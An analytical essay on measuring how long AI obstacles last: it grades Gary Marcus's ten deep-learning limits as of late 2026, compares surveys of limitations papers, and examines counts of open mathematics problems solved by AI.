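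An obstacle that researchers abandon should still be counted as open. For example, the mathematician Rob Kirby published a list of 80 open problems in topology, the study of deformable shapes, in 1978, and a second list in 1997. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024), most of the problems were still unsolved when mathematicians met in October 2023 to write a third list, but many had gone out of style. Counting the unfashionable problems as finished would greatly overstate the rate of success.

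### Marcus's ten limits

MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* reported on Marcus's list on 3 January 2018, so all ten limits were published nearly nine years before December 2026. The list is fixed and dated, and Marcus was trying to identify serious weaknesses. It does not fully meet the first step of the procedure, because it is famous and parts of its record are well known. The grades below also come from a single reading of the evidence rather than a panel with both views, so each row of the table gives the strongest case for a different grade.

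| Limit | Grade in late 2026 | Main evidence | Strongest contrary grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Reduced | Language models can learn a new task from a definition or a few examples. | Standing: pre-training takes far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. |
| Learns superficially and transfers little | Reduced | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version of Chollet's ARC benchmark, which tests unfamiliar tasks. | Standing: familiar associations still mislead models, as in the question about walking to a car wash. |
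| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Removed | Networks have mastered SCAN's "jump" test, and models write long programs full of nested instructions. | Standing: nobody has built phrases and clauses into the networks' design. |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Removed | Models routinely combine facts from several documents with background knowledge. | Reduced: some models got over a third of everyday trick questions wrong. |
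| Is not transparent | Standing | Researchers have no generally accepted measure of how well they can explain a network's answer. | Reduced: reasoning models write out their steps, although these may not match what the network computed. |
| Makes poor use of prior knowledge | Reduced | Models have broad general knowledge and can run software that contains known physical laws. | Removed: they can answer the common-sense questions that Marcus used as examples. |
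| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Reduced | Claude Opus 5.5 chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than the best of the recruited experts. | Standing: a model may only be repeating what its training text says about causes. |
| Assumes a stable world | Reduced | Web search and long contexts give models recent information. | Standing: companies usually keep a model's weights fixed after release. |
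| Cannot be fully trusted | Reduced | In OpenAI's tests, answers with major factual errors fell from 22% with o3 to 4.8% with GPT-5. | Standing: tiny changes to a picture still fool the best image classifiers. |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Standing | The best models answer about 97% of easy questions correctly once, but only 86% consistently. | Reduced: engineers can surround a model with tests and proof checkers that catch its mistakes. |

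The grade for open-ended inference is probably the most disputable. Marcus wrote that no deep learning system could draw such inferences "with anything like human-level accuracy". Current models meet that low standard in most ordinary conversations. A sceptic could point to models recommending walking to a car wash, a mistake a person would almost never make. The limit as Marcus worded it is gone, but someone who cares about models working unsupervised could reasonably say it has only been reduced.

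The grade for engineering depends on what engineers need. Marcus contrasted networks with aircraft, whose designers build complex systems from simpler ones with sound guarantees. Companies have since built very popular products on language models without such guarantees. They mostly test a model, watch how it performs and restrict what it can do. This works well for many products, but it is a way around the limit Marcus described.

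### How the total changes with the definition

Marcus illustrated several limits with small tests of a kind that today's chatbots handle easily. He defined a "schmister" as a sister aged over 10 but under 21, and pointed out that a person can apply the word at once. He asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He also cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage cut the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75% to 36%.

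But passing the examples is weak evidence that a limit has gone, partly because they have been on the web for nearly nine years. An experiment Marcus ran in 1997 shows another reason. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even binary numbers always end in 0, so the networks had learned to always output 0 as the last digit.

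A plain network trained in this way would make the same mistake today. A language model that sees the same even numbers in its context can easily copy 15, because its training data included many examples of copying. People who judge by whether models can do the task will therefore say that the limit has gone, while those who judge by whether networks generalise beyond their training data will say that companies have mostly avoided it by training on almost everything.

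| What counts as success | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Nobody can still demonstrate the weakness, even with a test designed to expose it | 0 |
| The limit no longer affects ordinary work | 2 |
| Current chatbots handle the verbal examples that Marcus gave | 6 |
| Researchers have removed or clearly reduced the limit | 8 |

The six limits are data, transfer, hierarchy, inference, prior knowledge and causation. For the other four, Marcus gave no verbal examples that a chatbot could pass or fail. An optimist who quotes the eight and a sceptic who quotes the zero would both be reporting the same evidence accurately, so the definition has to be set before the grading.

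The ten limits also overlap. Marcus wrote that many of his problems could be seen as extensions of one, the failure to generalise beyond the training data, and he presented the difficulty of engineering as a consequence of the other nine. Training on far more text eased several limits at once, so the eight successes amount to perhaps two or three independent ones. The failures overlap too, since it is hard to guarantee the behaviour of a network that nobody can explain.

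Overcoming a limit on Marcus's list also doesn't show that he made a bad prediction. Nine of his ten headings include the words "thus far", and he recommended adding other methods to deep learning, not abandoning it. His list describes obstacles, so it can be used to measure how long they lasted, but scoring his foresight would require his forecasts.

An earlier grading shows why the procedure calls for graders with both views. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2020), Tsimenidis reviewed most of Marcus's concerns and concluded that the limits were "neither unimportant nor diminishing over time". But GPT-3 had come out that May and could already pick up some new tasks from a few examples. Tsimenidis also wrote that networks give every word of a sentence equal weight, although transformers had been weighting words differently since 2017. He added a limit of his own, the inability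 to infer the existence of things nobody can observe directly, such as gravity. That may be a good candidate for a new list, but adding it to an old one partway through changes the denominator.

### Longer lists of limitations

Marcus's list is a small sample of ten items chosen by one critic. Two recent studies collected thousands of statements about limitations, and each avoids some of the list's problems.

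*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and kept the 64,110 that contained at least one of 90 keywords. A language model then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 on how much it discussed the limitations of language models. The team checked the model's ratings against human ratings of 445 papers, and ended up with 14,648 papers on limitations. Reasoning was the most common topic, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security.

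Such a collection is much harder to bias than a personal list. Comparing the two also shows what one critic can miss. Marcus covered reasoning and generalisation at length, but he mentioned bias only in passing and did not list attacks on chatbots, which hardly existed in 2018. These gaps fit Patel's prediction that people will keep noticing new obstacles.

But a popular research topic is too broad to time as a single obstacle. "Reasoning", for example, covers thousands of separate complaints, only some of which researchers have dealt with. The number of papers on a topic also measures attention more than difficulty. Researchers often mention a limitation because they have a remedy to offer. Of the 445 papers that people rated, the largest group, 169 papers, mentioned a limitation only briefly, for instance to justify a new method, and nine were entirely about limitations. A list that included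 many of the brief mentions would favour obstacles that somebody already had an idea for removing.

Since late 2022, leading conferences on language processing have required every accepted paper to include a section on its own limitations. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,067 limitations sections from 2020 to 2025. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the new rule, only 95 lacked a separate section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere, so almost no authors are missing from the record by choice.

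The drawback is that these sections are about individual studies. An author who admits to testing only one language has described a gap in the study, which may have no bearing on what networks can do. Someone would have to use a written rule to pick out the statements about networks in general.

Both studies used language models to sort the text, which could hide new obstacles. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared their system with human coders on limitations that did not fit any existing category. It recognised 61% of them as new, put 35% into an existing category that the coders found acceptable, and missed 4%. This is good enough for many purposes, but a historian who wants to know when people first noticed an obstacle could find it filed under an older name.

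The best way to measure how long obstacles last is probably to draw a random sample of dated statements from one of these collections and grade it every few years. Neither goes back far enough to tell how many obstacles last ten years. Marcus's list is older but much smaller, so a historian would need both kinds of source.

### Counting open problems in mathematics

This task is easier in mathematics, where a problem has an exact statement and a proof settles it. To measure the recent wave of AI results, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top ones have been solved. Every problem above the cut-off is included, whether or not an AI company has announced anything about it.

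Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. djbinder also used the fixed list to test whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people produced in the previous decade.

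A ranking like this must count only mentions from before the problems were solved, because a solution attracts papers and could move a problem up the list. A problem's fame also doesn't show how hard it is, and AI companies have good reasons to try famous problems first. So the 32% describes well-known problems, and the rate for obscure ones could be higher or lower.

Company announcements are much harder to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but Brown did not say how many. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that it had given its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on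 372, or 9%. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%.

The October figure also depends on the definition of "solved". OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000. In another 27%, the model had solved special cases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether those were harder or just different. Even so, a 6% success rate on problems that professional mathematicians had left open is impressive, and the result is more convincing because OpenAI published the total of 4,000.

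The mathematician Terence Tao described the usual practice in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom responded with a closed list of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the others solved none.

Selection biases that result in the opposite direction. Bloom chose the 68 problems, partly for their difficulty, from 652 that were still open in August 2026. AI had solved some of Erdős's problems by then, so those could not appear on the list. The remaining problems were probably harder for AI than the original collection, so 3% understates what AI had achieved on Erdős's problems as a whole. A list fixed in 2020 would have avoided this bias.

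The choice of ranking matters too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important. It keeps solved problems at their original ranks, which is good practice. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 problems among OpenAI's October results. But ProofAtlas lists 243 of the 500 as open with some cases solved, so a count that includes partial results could be several times higher than one that excludes them. Language models may also rate the kinds of problem they know most about as more important.

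A low bar for what counts as a problem can inflate a total even more. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' AI agents had reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November 2026. Many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Some results were already known, and some were valid proofs of statements that mistranslated the original question.

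Naming a problem in advance is a simpler protection, and it works even for a single case. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky's argument that until November 2026 it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because for decades people had named it more often than any other problem as the one to watch. The Clay Institute's seven Millennium problems, fixed in 2000, are a small closed list of problems named in advance. Grigori Perelman solved one within a few years, AI solved two in the autumn of 2026, and four are still open.

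Researchers could apply djbinder's design to neural networks by taking the 2022 papers in Kostikova and colleagues' collection, ranking specific limitations by how many papers mention them, and grading the top 100, including any since forgotten. The ranking would be fairly easy, but the grading would be much harder. A computer can check whether someone has proved a theorem, but there is no comparable check for whether a model understands cause and effect.
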